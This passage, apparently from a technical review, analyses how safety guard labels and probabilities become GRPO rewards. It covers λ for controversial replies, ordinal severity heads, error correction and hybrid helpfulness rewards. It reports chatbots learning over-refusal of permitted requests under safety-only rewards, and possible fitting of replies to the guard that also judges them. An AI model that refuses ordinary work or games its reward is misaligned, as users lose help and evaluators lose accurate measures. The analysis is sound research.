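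These averages can't include every unsafe reply, because Llama Guard 3 flagged only about a tenth of those at level 1. Even if it had put 100% on unsafe for that tenth and 50% for the rest, the average would have been about 55%. Yin and colleagues probably averaged over only the replies that each guard had flagged. If so, a guard's confidence is a poor indicator of how severe a flagged reply is. Severe replies are still more likely to be flagged, and Llama Guard 3 flagged about three-quarters of those at levels 3 and 4.

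A second comparison is closer to GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt. For 279 questions with several replies, Yin and colleagues checked whether ranking the replies by probability gave the same order as ranking them by severity. The orders differed for 56 questions (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. BingoGuard made the most ranking errors, although its averages followed severity better.

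Training a guard to predict the severity level works better than inferring the level from the guard's confidence. BingoGuard's F1 score, averaged over the levels, was 78.4%, while GPT-4o scored 54.3% with five examples in its prompt.

### The ordinal head in SafeAtlas-VL

Ordinary fine-tuning treats the names of safety levels as unrelated words. If the right answer is level 1, the training penalty depends only on how little probability the model gave to level 1, regardless of whether the rest went to level 2 or level 5. Wang and colleagues add an ordinal head, a component that builds in the order of the levels. It works in five steps:

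1. A small network reads the guard's internal state at the last token of the input and outputs one number, the latent risk $r$. The guard itself stays frozen while this network trains.
2. The head learns four thresholds, $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \beta_3 < \beta_4$, which are the same for every input. Each is the previous one plus a positive amount, so they can't change order.
3. For each threshold, the head computes the probability that the level is higher than $k$, which is $\sigma(r - \beta_k)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.
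4. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each level. For example, the probability of level 3 is the probability of exceeding level 2 minus the probability of exceeding level 3.
5. The head averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the expected level to a score from 0 to 100.

With illustrative thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and a latent risk of 0.4, the probabilities of exceeding levels 1 to 4 are 91.7%, 71.1%, 35.4% and 10.9%. The five levels then have probabilities of 8.3%, 20.6%, 35.7%, 24.5% and 10.9%, and the expected level is 3.09. The score is 52, which is also the average of the four exceedance probabilities in percent.

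Wang and colleagues expected hard labels to make the head overconfident, so during training they spread each label over its neighbours. With the width they chose, the target for an example at level 3 is about 53% on level 3, 22% on each neighbour and 1.5% on each end. For level 1, the target is about 69% on level 1 and most of the rest on level 2. A head that reproduced the level 1 target exactly would give a plainly safe reply a score of about 8, and would be only 69% confident in the label even if that label were always right. The level probabilities need their own calibration check because their spread reflects the chosen width.

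The ordinal head improves F1 only slightly over the continuous score from the label words. The best average F1 across the three model sizes was 80.9 with either that score or a head trained on hard labels, and 81.2 with a head trained on spread labels. Training the added heads for the largest model took about 20 hours on eight H200 GPUs, so a developer who already has good token scores may not find the heads worthwhile.

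Comparisons with human judgments support the score more strongly. For each of 600 pairs, five annotators chose the riskier item or called the two equal. When the scores differed by at least 50 points, the annotators' most common choice was the higher-scored item in 96.6% of pairs. This fell to 52.5% for differences of 5 to 15 points and 34.4% for differences below 5 points, with many ties. Small differences are therefore mostly noise, but GRPO can amplify them because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two replies, scores of 10 and 13 produce the same advantages as scores of 10 and 90.

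The head also assumes that every input fits on a single line from safe to unsafe. Suppose a reply uses slang that the guard can't interpret, and the right probabilities are 50% safe, 50% unsafe and almost nothing for controversial. In a three-class head with thresholds of −1 and 1, a latent risk of 0 gives 27% safe, 46% controversial and 27% unsafe, so controversial becomes the most likely label only because the guard lacks information. An unordered guard can give this reply different probabilities from one that is actually controversial.

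Converting the levels to a score assumes that they are equally spaced, so that moving from level 1 to 2 matters as much as moving from level 4 to 5. The levels come from disagreement between guards, so a score of 52 suggests that the guards were split rather than that the harm is moderate.

### A reward model that reads the policy

Jiang and colleagues' Configurable Safety Reward Model takes the conversation, the reply and a written safety policy as input. It outputs a label and a reward between 0 and 1 based on the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". The drug-advice charity and the homework helper could supply their own policies and get different rewards for the same festival advice, without needing a "controversial" label.

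The researchers wanted the reward to reflect severity as well as the choice between two labels. For each category of harm, a language model listed types of violation, such as pictures of severed body parts under violence, and sorted them by severity. It then wrote guidelines that forbade only the worst types, or the worst few, and so on. The reward model learned to give a reply a higher reward under a looser guideline than under a stricter one. (The printed formula for this part of the training appears to favour the opposite order, probably because two terms are swapped, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.)

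Language models don't always follow instructions about what a guideline should allow. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept a pair of guidelines only if, with 95% confidence, the stricter one flagged more than 95% of the replies that the looser one flagged. Even with no exceptions, the looser guideline must flag at least 59 replies for a pair to pass this test. They inspected 100 of the surviving pairs, and 85 had the intended order.

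About 70% of the training pairs consist of the same reply under different guidelines. The rest come from Safe-RLHF and compare different replies to the same prompt, as GRPO requires. On Safe-RLHF test pairs chosen for safety, the reward model picked the safer reply 76.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for Llama 3.1, the best of the other models. On BeaverTails conversations with stricter and looser guidelines, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for Llama Guard 3. Jiang and colleagues built the BeaverTails test with the same procedure as the training data, so the Safe-RLHF result is better evidence that the model can rank replies.

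The reward model also learned from policies with an added category that made a particular reply safe or unsafe. Jiang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the stricter and looser guidelines account for most of the improvement in calibration. Adding the guidelines reduced smooth ECE on CoSApien from 14.1% to 12.3%, and adding the new categories then reduced it to 7.6%. The pattern on BeaverTails was similar. The guidelines helped more than the new categories only on WildGuardMix.

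Ordering by severity might even damage calibration. If a reply clearly breaks both guidelines, a calibrated model should give it almost no chance of being safe under either, but the ordering objective still pushes the two values apart. SafeAtlas-VL's head avoids this conflict because it has several levels, but it applies one standard to every service. A guard that takes a written policy as input and has separate outputs for the label and the severity would avoid mixing the two quantities.

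## Assigning numbers to the three labels

Using a guard's labels in GRPO requires a number for each label. A safe reply gets 1, an unsafe reply gets 0, and a controversial reply gets λ, a value from 0 to 1. The strict reading corresponds to λ = 0 and the loose reading to λ = 1. A filter has to use one of these two readings, but a reward can also use a value in between.

### Why only the middle value matters

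Fixing the two ends at 1 and 0 costs the trainer nothing, provided that safety is the only reward and the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. If the trainer adds a number $b$ to every reward in a group, the mean also rises by $b$, and the two cancel. If the trainer multiplies every reward by a positive number $a$, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation both grow by the same factor:

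$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \cdot \text{mean} + b)}{a \cdot \text{std}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}.$$

Suppose the trainer picks any rewards $S$, $C$ and $U$ for safe, controversial and unsafe replies, with $S$ above $U$. They have the same effect as 1, λ and 0 with

$$\lambda = \frac{C - U}{S - U}.$$

Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 are therefore equivalent to λ = 0.5. A trainer who wants to punish unsafe replies more harshly might lower their reward to −9. This raises λ to 0.9, which mainly makes controversial replies count as nearly as good as safe ones. The harsher penalty changes nothing in a group with only safe and unsafe replies.

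The rule does not hold for negative multipliers, which reverse the sign of every advantage, so a developer must reverse a risk score before using it as a reward. The tiny constant that programs add to the standard deviation also breaks the rule slightly, but this matters only when the rewards in a group are extremely close together. Adding another reward, such as one for helpfulness, has a larger effect because the scale of the safety reward then determines its weight.

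Some algorithms subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. One is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. With these algorithms, adding a constant to all rewards still doesn't change the advantages, but doubling the rewards doubles every advantage.

### What the middle value stands for

One way to choose λ is to ask how many of the chatbot's intended uses would reject a controversial reply. Let $q$ be that share. A use that accepts the reply values it at 1, like a safe one, and a use that rejects it values it at 0, like an unsafe one. The average value is

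$$\lambda = (1-q) \times 1 + q \times 0 = 1 - q.$$

This fits the part of the definition in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* about disagreement between applications. If ten services with equal traffic use a chatbot and three of them forbid advice like the festival reply, $q$ is 0.3 and λ is 0.7. With unequal traffic, each service should count in proportion to its share of the traffic.

For a single service, $q$ is the share of controversial replies that its own policy forbids, so the sample used to choose between the strict and loose readings also gives λ. The drug-advice charity has a $q$ of 6%, so its λ is 0.94, and the homework helper has a $q$ of 75%, so its λ is 0.25. Replies that every policy forbids but that are hard for the guard to classify raise $q$, no matter how tolerant the services are.

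The formula assumes that a forbidden controversial reply is as bad as an unsafe one, which is often too harsh. The homework helper doesn't want its chatbot to give festival advice, but it would still much prefer that to instructions for a bomb. If it values a forbidden controversial reply at $v$ on the scale from 0 to 1, the average becomes

$$\lambda = 1 - q(1 - v).$$

With $q$ = 0.75 and $v$ = 0.6, λ rises from 0.25 to 0.70, so the choice of λ can depend as much on how bad the unsafe replies are as on how many services object to the controversial ones.

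A trainer can check a proposed λ by comparing two pairs of replies. At λ = 0.5, two controversial replies earn the same total reward as one safe reply and one unsafe reply. A trainer who would rather have two pieces of borderline drug advice than a harmless answer and a bomb recipe would want λ above 0.5.

The middle value, λ, affects how strongly training discourages controversial replies and whether it favors them over unsafe ones. It isn't a target frequency, so setting it to 0.7 doesn't teach a chatbot to give controversial replies 70% of the time. With safety as the only reward, a safe reply gets a higher reward than a controversial one at every λ below 1, and a chatbot can get the full reward by refusing everything.

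Evaluations also involve a choice of λ. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training chatbots to see through misleading questions, counts both unsafe and controversial verdicts from Qwen3Guard as failures, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0. A chatbot trained at λ = 0.7 could score worse on this measure than one trained at λ = 0, even if it were better suited to the services it is used in.

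### How the advantages change with λ

In an illustrative group of eight replies, the guard labels four safe, two controversial and two unsafe. At λ = 0.5, the rewards add up to 5, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.415. A safe reply's reward is 0.375 above the mean, which gives an advantage of +0.90.

| λ | Mean | Standard deviation | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
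| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.415 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.421 | +0.65 | +0.42 | −1.72 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

At λ = 0, training discourages controversial replies, such as drug advice with a caution attached, as strongly as unsafe ones, such as a bomb recipe. At λ = 0.5, it still discourages controversial replies, but a fifth as strongly as unsafe ones. Somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, training starts to encourage controversial replies.

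The turning point depends on the rest of the group. In a group with $s$ safe and $u$ unsafe replies, controversial replies have a positive advantage when λ is above the group's mean, and a little algebra reduces this to

$$\lambda > \frac{s}{s+u}.$$

In the group above, the turning point is 4/6, or about 0.67. The number of controversial replies doesn't affect it.

The same λ can therefore have opposite effects at different stages of training. Suppose an untrained chatbot answers a difficult prompt with one safe, two controversial and five unsafe replies. At λ = 0.5, the controversial replies have an advantage of +0.71, so training makes them more likely. If the chatbot later gives five safe, two controversial and one unsafe reply to the same prompt, the controversial replies have an advantage of −0.71, and training makes them less likely. A middle value of λ first shifts the chatbot from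 unsafe replies towards controversial ones, and then from controversial replies towards safe ones. With λ = 0.9, the second shift begins only when more than nine in ten of the replies labelled safe or unsafe are safe.

### Groups with only two labels

In many groups, the replies have only two of the three labels. Call the higher of the two rewards $h$ and the lower one $l$, and suppose that $k$ of the $G$ replies earn $h$. Both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to the gap $h - l$, so the gap cancels:

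$$\hat{A}_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Only the number of replies with each label remains. In these groups, λ matters only in whether it equals the other reward, as the table shows for groups of eight.

| Group | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe, 4 controversial | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 4 controversial, 4 unsafe | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
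| 4 safe, 4 unsafe | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |

A trainer who sets λ to 0.99 probably wants controversial replies to count as almost as good as safe ones. But in a group with only safe and controversial replies, GRPO discourages the controversial ones exactly as much as it would at λ = 0. The effect disappears at λ = 1.

The strict reading (λ = 0) has the opposite problem. It gives controversial and unsafe replies the same reward, 0, so the chatbot learns nothing from a group that contains only those two labels. This matters on prompts where the chatbot does not yet give any safe replies. Even a λ of 0.01 would let training favor the controversial replies on those prompts, and it would barely change the advantages in groups that contain all three labels.

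The exact value of λ matters more often on harder prompts. Suppose that a chatbot's replies are 90% safe, 7% controversial and 3% unsafe, and that each reply in a group of eight is an independent draw. Then 43% of groups contain only safe replies and provide no training signal. Another 35% mix safe and controversial replies, 13% mix safe and unsafe ones, and only 9% contain all three labels. Setting λ to 0.1 or 0.9 would give identical advantages in about 85% of the groups that provide a signal. On harder prompts, where half the replies are safe and a quarter fall into each of the other classes, 80% of groups contain all three labels, so the choice of λ affects most groups.

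A trainer who wants the size of λ to matter in every group can skip dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, a group of four safe and four controversial replies has advantages of ±0.5 at λ = 0, ±0.05 at λ = 0.9 and ±0.005 at λ = 0.99. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), a paper on the safety training of chatbots that handle images, uses these unscaled advantages by default and keeps standard GRPO as the baseline.

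El Mansouri and colleagues explain that the division keeps the updates for different prompts at similar sizes, which makes training more stable, but also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all replies earn the same reward. Without the division, the trainer has to choose the overall size of the rewards again, because a larger reward then produces a larger update relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

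### Hard labels and expected rewards

So far each reply has received the number for its most likely label (a hard label). If the trainer has the guard's probabilities, the alternative is an expected reward, which averages the three numbers with the probabilities as weights:

$$r = p(\text{safe}) \times 1 + p(\text{controversial}) \times \lambda + p(\text{unsafe}) \times 0 = p(\text{safe}) + \lambda\, p(\text{controversial}).$$

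The guard labels both replies in the earlier pair Safe, with probabilities of 99% and 45%. If it gives Controversial the remaining 1% for the first and 40% for the second, their expected rewards at λ = 0.5 are 0.995 and 0.65, so training can prefer the reply that is more clearly safe. The expected reward also avoids a sudden drop when the most likely label changes. If the second reply's probabilities for Safe and Controversial were swapped, its hard reward would fall from 1 to 0.5, but its expected reward would fall only from 0.65 to 0.625.

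Expected rewards are almost never equal, so GRPO can amplify small differences in nearly every group. If seven plainly safe replies have an expected reward of 0.995 and an eighth has 0.985, the seven have advantages of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65, the same as if the guard had labelled seven replies safe and one unsafe. The trainer can prevent this by skipping groups whose rewards hardly differ, by rounding the rewards, or by using unscaled advantages.

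Expected rewards also combine disagreement between services about a reply with the guard's uncertainty about its label. At λ = 0.5, a reply that is certainly controversial earns 0.5, and so does one that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This is acceptable if the trainer cares only about the average outcome, but a cautious trainer may prefer to leave the second reply out of training and have someone check it.

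#### A formula for guards with two labels

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used guard probabilities as a reward in one of their comparison experiments. Their own method has a chatbot write safe training examples, filters these with a guard and fine-tunes the chatbot on what remains. To compare it with reinforcement learning, they also trained the smallest Qwen3 chatbot with GRPO, sampling eight replies per prompt. The safety reward was

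$$r_{\text{safety}} = \frac{p(\text{safe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}.$$

A second reward gave 1 for a reply with correctly marked reasoning and 0 otherwise. When every reply in a group is correctly marked, this adds 1 to each reply's total reward and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

The GRPO run lowered the paper's combined safety measure from 48.2% to 37.0% (lower is better), while the self-generated examples lowered it to 29.7%. The measure averages the share of harmful replies on three test sets with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth. Llama Guard 3 both judged harm on the three sets and supplied the GRPO reward, so part of the improvement under GRPO may come from fitting replies to this guard's judgments.

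The formula is right for a guard with only two labels, such as Llama Guard 3, because it returns the normalised probability of safe. A developer who copied it for Qwen3Guard would discard the controversial class. If the guard gives a reply probabilities of 4% safe, 95% controversial and 1% unsafe, the formula returns 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80, whereas the expected reward at λ = 0.5 is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.515.

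The formula's reward is also unstable. If the two small probabilities swap, it drops from 0.80 to 0.20, while the expected reward drops only from 0.515 to 0.485. The two methods can also rank two replies in opposite orders. A reply with 70% safe, 2% controversial and 28% unsafe gets 0.71 from either method, which is below the controversial reply's 0.80 under the formula but well above its expected reward of 0.515.

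The two-label formula equals the expected reward with λ set to $p(\text{safe})/(p(\text{safe})+p(\text{unsafe}))$. A trainer using it would therefore give the middle label a different value for every reply, and would take that value from the least reliable part of the guard's output.

#### Why calibration matters more with three labels

Expected rewards are only as good as the probabilities behind them. With two labels, temperature scaling changes the size of the rewards but never their order, because a reply with a higher probability of safe before scaling still has a higher one afterwards. With three labels, the order can change:

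| | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe | Expected reward, λ = 0.5 | After scaling with $T$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Reply B | 79% | 1% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Scaling would switch the reply that GRPO reinforces from B to A, because flattening the probabilities moves more weight to unsafe in B than in A. The trainer therefore needs to calibrate the three probabilities before combining them. *Safety as a Budget* corrects its safety penalty with an isotonic map, a fitted curve that can stretch or compress scores but never puts a lower score above a higher one. Such a map could correct the size of the combined reward, but not the order of replies A and B.

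When the guard is badly calibrated and there are too few human labels to recalibrate it, hard labels are the safer choice. They discard information, but their errors are easy to count in a table of human labels against guard labels.

### Correcting the rewards for the guard's errors

That table also shows how far the guard's errors distort the reward. In the balanced illustrative sample of 300 replies from the check against human judgement, people called 100 replies safe. The guard labelled 95 of these safe, 4 controversial and 1 unsafe, so at λ = 0.5 their average reward is 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.97 instead of 1. By the same calculation, replies that people call controversial receive 0.55 on average instead of 0.5, and unsafe replies receive 0.125 instead of 0.

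Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give a way to remove this distortion. Write the table as a matrix $C$, with a row for each true class and the guard's labels as columns, so that each row adds up to 1. Let $R$ be the list of rewards that the three true classes deserve. The trainer then pays

$$\hat{R} = C^{-1} R$$

for the guard's labels. For every true class, the average reward after the guard's errors is now exactly the deserved one. With target values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the corrected rewards come to about 1.04, 0.44 and −0.15. For replies that people call controversial, the average is 0.30 × 1.04 + 0.50 × 0.44 + 0.20 × (−0.15), which is 0.5 apart from rounding.

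These numbers look different from the original ones, but standard GRPO hardly notices. After shifting and stretching them so that safe is 1 and unsafe is 0, λ is 0.49. In the earlier group of four safe, two controversial and two unsafe replies, the advantages change from +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51 to +0.91, −0.31 and −1.50. At the ends of the range, the correction has a much larger effect:

| Target rewards | Corrected: safe | Corrected: controversial | Corrected: unsafe | λ after rescaling |
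|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.08 | −0.67 | 0.06 | −0.71 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.04 | 0.44 | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 1.55 | −0.35 | 1.41 |

Under the strict reading, the corrected reward for the label Controversial is lower than the one for Unsafe. The guard labels 30% of truly controversial replies safe, and each of these earns 1.08, so the correction has to subtract a lot from replies labelled Controversial to bring the class's average back to 0. The averages are then correct, but a chatbot would earn more by moving from replies labelled Controversial to replies labelled Unsafe. Under the loose reading, a Controversial label earns more than a Safe one.

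A guard's accuracy varies with the topic, the language and the chatbot that wrote the reply, but Wang, Liu and Li assume that its errors depend only on the true class. Under that assumption, every controversial reply has the same 30% chance of receiving the label Safe, whatever its topic or wording. In practice, a controversial reply that opens with a warning may receive that label more often than the same advice without one. Training would then favour the warning, and a correction based on average error rates wouldn't remove that incentive.

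The matrix must also have an inverse, which it lacks if, for example, the guard treats two true classes exactly the same way. If the matrix is close to having no inverse, the corrected rewards become large and vary widely from one reply to the next. Wang, Liu and Li show that their upper limit on the number of training samples needed grows with $1/\det(C)^2$, where the determinant is 1 for a perfect guard. The illustrative matrix has a determinant of 0.34, which makes the limit about 8.5 times as high as for a perfect guard. They derive this for Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action, so it is only a rough guide to GRPO.

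Small samples add further error. If the guard had labelled 40 of the 100 controversial replies correctly instead of 50, and called the other 10 unsafe, the correction for a target of 0.5 would give λ = 0.66 after rescaling. Chance alone can easily produce a change of 10 replies in a sample of 100. The trainer can limit this error by mixing the original and corrected rewards, which Wang, Liu and Li suggest as a compromise between bias and variance.

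A less drastic correction values each label by what the replies that receive it probably are. In the illustrative traffic of 10,000 replies, the guard labels 755 controversial, and people would call 360 of these safe, 350 controversial and 45 unsafe. At a target of 0.5, their average value is (360 + 175)/755 = 0.71. Safe labels are worth 0.99 and Unsafe labels 0.34, which gives λ = 0.57 after rescaling. With the strict target, λ is still 0.36, because nearly half of the replies that the guard calls controversial are safe. The labels stay in a sensible order, but the result depends on how common each class is, so the trainer has to recalculate it as the chatbot's replies change. The average reward for each true class is also no longer exact.

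#### Evidence from training with corrected rewards

In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, using the corrected rewards raised the average score of the training algorithm PPO on five Atari games by 84.6% when 10% of the rewards were wrong, and by 80.8% when 30% were wrong. These results are encouraging, but Atari games are very different from chatbot safety.

El Mansouri and colleagues study errors in GRPO itself, for rewards of 0 and 1. With only two labels, inverting the matrix can do no more than shift and stretch the rewards, so within a group the division by the standard deviation cancels it. Errors still weaken training across many groups. If the scorer wrongly rewards a share $\rho^+$ of bad replies and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, the average signal shrinks by the factor

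$$(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde{\sigma}$ that of the observed ones. With both error rates at 10%, a chatbot that succeeds half the time keeps 80% of the signal, while one that succeeds 90% of the time keeps only 62%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, training still improves on the original model but settles at a lower success rate than it would with perfect rewards.

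They then estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected the training signal for those errors. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming, compared with the same reward models without correction. A program can check the answers to these tasks, which makes error rates easier to measure than in safety. A three-class guard would require six error rates instead of two, and people would first have to decide the true label of each reply in the sample.

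### Values in published work

Published rewards and scores use several spacings. The simpler reward in Qwen's experiment amounts to λ = 0, and any-guardrail's risk score, once reversed, amounts to λ = 0.5.

*MOCC-R1* (2026), a paper on training a model to write counselling replies, assigns unevenly spaced values to four labels. A language model rates how well each of two links holds in the chain of decisions behind a reply. The ratings Full, Substantial, Weak and None become 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, with the middle two slightly below the 0.67 and 0.33 that even spacing would give. The score is the lower of the two links' values, and it multiplies a reward for the reply's quality. Adding a constant to all four values would therefore change the training, unlike in GRPO with a single safety reward. A trainer could also use the lower value when a guard labels a chatbot's reasoning and its answer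 separately.

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer, five-point scale. Its GRPO reward is a rating from Qwen3-32B. Replies to safety prompts are rated for safety and helpfulness together, and other replies for task performance. If the points are evenly spaced, the middle one corresponds to 0.5. The experiments vary the training prompts and starting models but not the scale, so they provide no evidence about the spacing.

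Even spacing is easy to defend when the developer knows nothing about the service, but under the interpretation above, λ = 0.5 means that half the intended uses would reject a controversial reply. The homework helper's policy forbids 75% of controversial replies, so 0.5 is twice the value its sample supports, and little more than half the value the charity's sample supports.

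## Combining the safety score with helpfulness and refusal

A guard labels a polite refusal Safe, whatever the question. If the reward depends only on safety, refusing is the surest way to earn it, because a real attempt to answer is sometimes unsafe.

Suppose a chatbot replies to one prompt eight times, with three refusals and five real answers, and the guard labels three of the answers Safe and two Unsafe (all numbers illustrative). If refusals and safe answers get a reward of 1 and unsafe answers get 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Refusals and safe answers each have an advantage of +0.58, but the two unsafe answers bring the average advantage of real answers down to −0.35. Training therefore shifts the chatbot towards refusing, although three of its five answers got the same reward as a refusal. Once it refuses every time, all rewards are equal, so every advantage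 is zero and training doesn't move it back towards answering.

Adding harmless prompts to the training set wouldn't solve this, since a refusal to explain how to bake a cake is also safe. Such a reward doesn't penalize over-refusal, which means declining requests that the chatbot could have answered safely.

Rewards based on human ratings can have the same fault. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run at OpenAI after which the chatbot had a "perfect" safety score but refused every evaluation prompt that it should have answered. The human ratings contained too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model had not learned to score such refusals low.

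### Qwen's two rewards

The Qwen team trained a chatbot with each of two rewards. One, the guard-only reward described earlier, is 1 only when the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer Safe.

The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $h$ from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, which rates the final answer. In the notation of *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, slightly simplified,

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

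The minimum caps the reward for an unsafe answer at −10. An unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 receives −10, and one with a score of −12 receives −12. The unsafe case comes first, so a chatbot that works out a bomb recipe in its reasoning and then declines to share it still receives −10 or less.

With these caps, extra helpfulness can't make up for harm that the guard detects. A safe answer always outscores an unsafe one if its score is above −10. It is guaranteed to outscore a refusal only if its score is above −5, so a very poor answer could still score lower than a refusal. The Qwen team doesn't give the usual range of WorldPM's scores, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

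The caps also reduce the influence of helpfulness while unsafe replies are common. If four safe answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the answers scoring 4 and 2 have advantages of +1.34 and −0.45. If an unsafe reply at −10 replaces the answer scoring 1, those advantages become +0.75 and +0.40. The −10 reward inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the safe answers' advantages, so training mostly separates safe from unsafe replies and only later distinguishes good answers from mediocre ones.

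### Results for Qwen3-4B

The team trained Qwen3-4B with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer) on the filtered WildJailbreak prompts described earlier. The prompts include plain harmful requests and requests disguised to trick a chatbot. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones.

Because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards, the team judged safety with two other models, the large chatbot Qwen3-235B and the guard WildGuard, and also used WildGuard to count refusals. Using different judges helps to detect replies that score well only because of Qwen3Guard's errors. However, Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because an earlier version of it helped to label the guard's training data.

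| | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | | | |
| Original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 41.7% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% | 42.0% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 40.8% |
| **With thinking** | | | | | |
| Original | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 55.9% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% | 53.1% |
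| Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 51.2% |

The guard-only reward produced nearly perfect safety, but mainly by making the chatbot refuse. The frequent refusals seem limited to prompts like those in training, because the chatbot lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard v2, which measures how often a judge prefers its replies to general requests over a reference model's. Its score would almost certainly have fallen further if it had refused 95% of ordinary requests.

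The hybrid reward brought refusals back to their original level or lower, while safety stayed far above its original level. The size of the safety improvement depends on which model judges the replies. The Qwen team's summary cites WildGuard, which classified 1.9% of the hybrid chatbot's direct replies as unsafe. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe, about seven times as many, and 16.6% of replies with thinking. Before training, Qwen3-235B also classified more replies as unsafe than WildGuard did, but only about 1.5 times as many.

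The refusal column doesn't directly measure over-refusal. The paper doesn't specify which test prompts the column covers, but most are probably harmful. In a separate test with Qwen3Guard as the judge, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* found that the original Qwen3-4B refused none of WildJailbreak's 210 benign prompts. If Qwen's figures cover all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only chatbot refused about 2,135 of them in non-thinking mode, including at least 135 benign ones. The hybrid chatbot refused about 117, which could include more than half of the benign prompts or none of them. A separate refusal rate for the benign prompts would measure over-refusal directly.

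It is also debatable whether a low refusal rate on harmful prompts is desirable. Under the hybrid reward, a plain refusal of a bomb-making request scores at most −5, and a safe and useful reply scores higher. This suits a person who asks about self-harm and needs support, but a short refusal may be the better answer to someone who wants a bomb recipe.

In thinking mode, the hybrid chatbot's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The chatbot also lost 2.1 points on the mathematics test AIME25 and 0.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The Qwen team concludes that the chatbot "retains high general capability". That is fair for the two smaller drops, but the GPQA test needs to be repeated. If the team used the common 198-question version, the drop is about nine questions, which could be chance in a single run.

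### Whether the unsafe cap covers controversial replies

The hybrid formula uses the condition "is_unsafe", which the paper never defines. It could mean any label other than Safe, which would put controversial replies under the −10 cap, or only the label Unsafe. The text below the formula mentions "is_safe", which the guard-only reward defines as the label Safe alone, and this slightly favours the first reading.

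The difference matters for training. For example, a festival-goer asks about ecstasy and gets four replies. The first tells him where to buy it (unsafe, helpfulness 3), and the second refuses (helpfulness 1). The third suggests that he talk to a doctor (safe, helpfulness 2), and the fourth gives the harm-reduction advice from the earlier example (controversial, helpfulness 4).

| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if controversial is allowed | Advantage | Reward if controversial is capped | Advantage |
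|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 3 | −10 | −1.39 | −10 | −0.86 |
| Refusal | 1 | −5 | −0.49 | −5 | +0.15 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | +0.76 | 2 | +1.58 |
| Controversial | 4 | 4 | +1.12 | −10 | −0.86 |

If the reward allows controversial replies, training favours the harm-reduction advice most, as the drug-advice charity would want. If the cap applies, training discourages that advice as strongly as it discourages directions to a dealer, and the refusal's advantage becomes positive.

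The refusal benefits because its reward stays at −5 while the group's mean drops from −2.25 to −5.75. A safe answer that scores 2 is 7 points above a refusal, and an unsafe reply at −10 is 5 points below it. In a group with only these three kinds of reply, training therefore encourages refusals when unsafe replies outnumber safe answers by more than 1.4 to 1. The hybrid reward can still teach a chatbot to refuse on prompts where it rarely produces a safe answer, and capping the scores of controversial replies makes groups that favor refusal more common.

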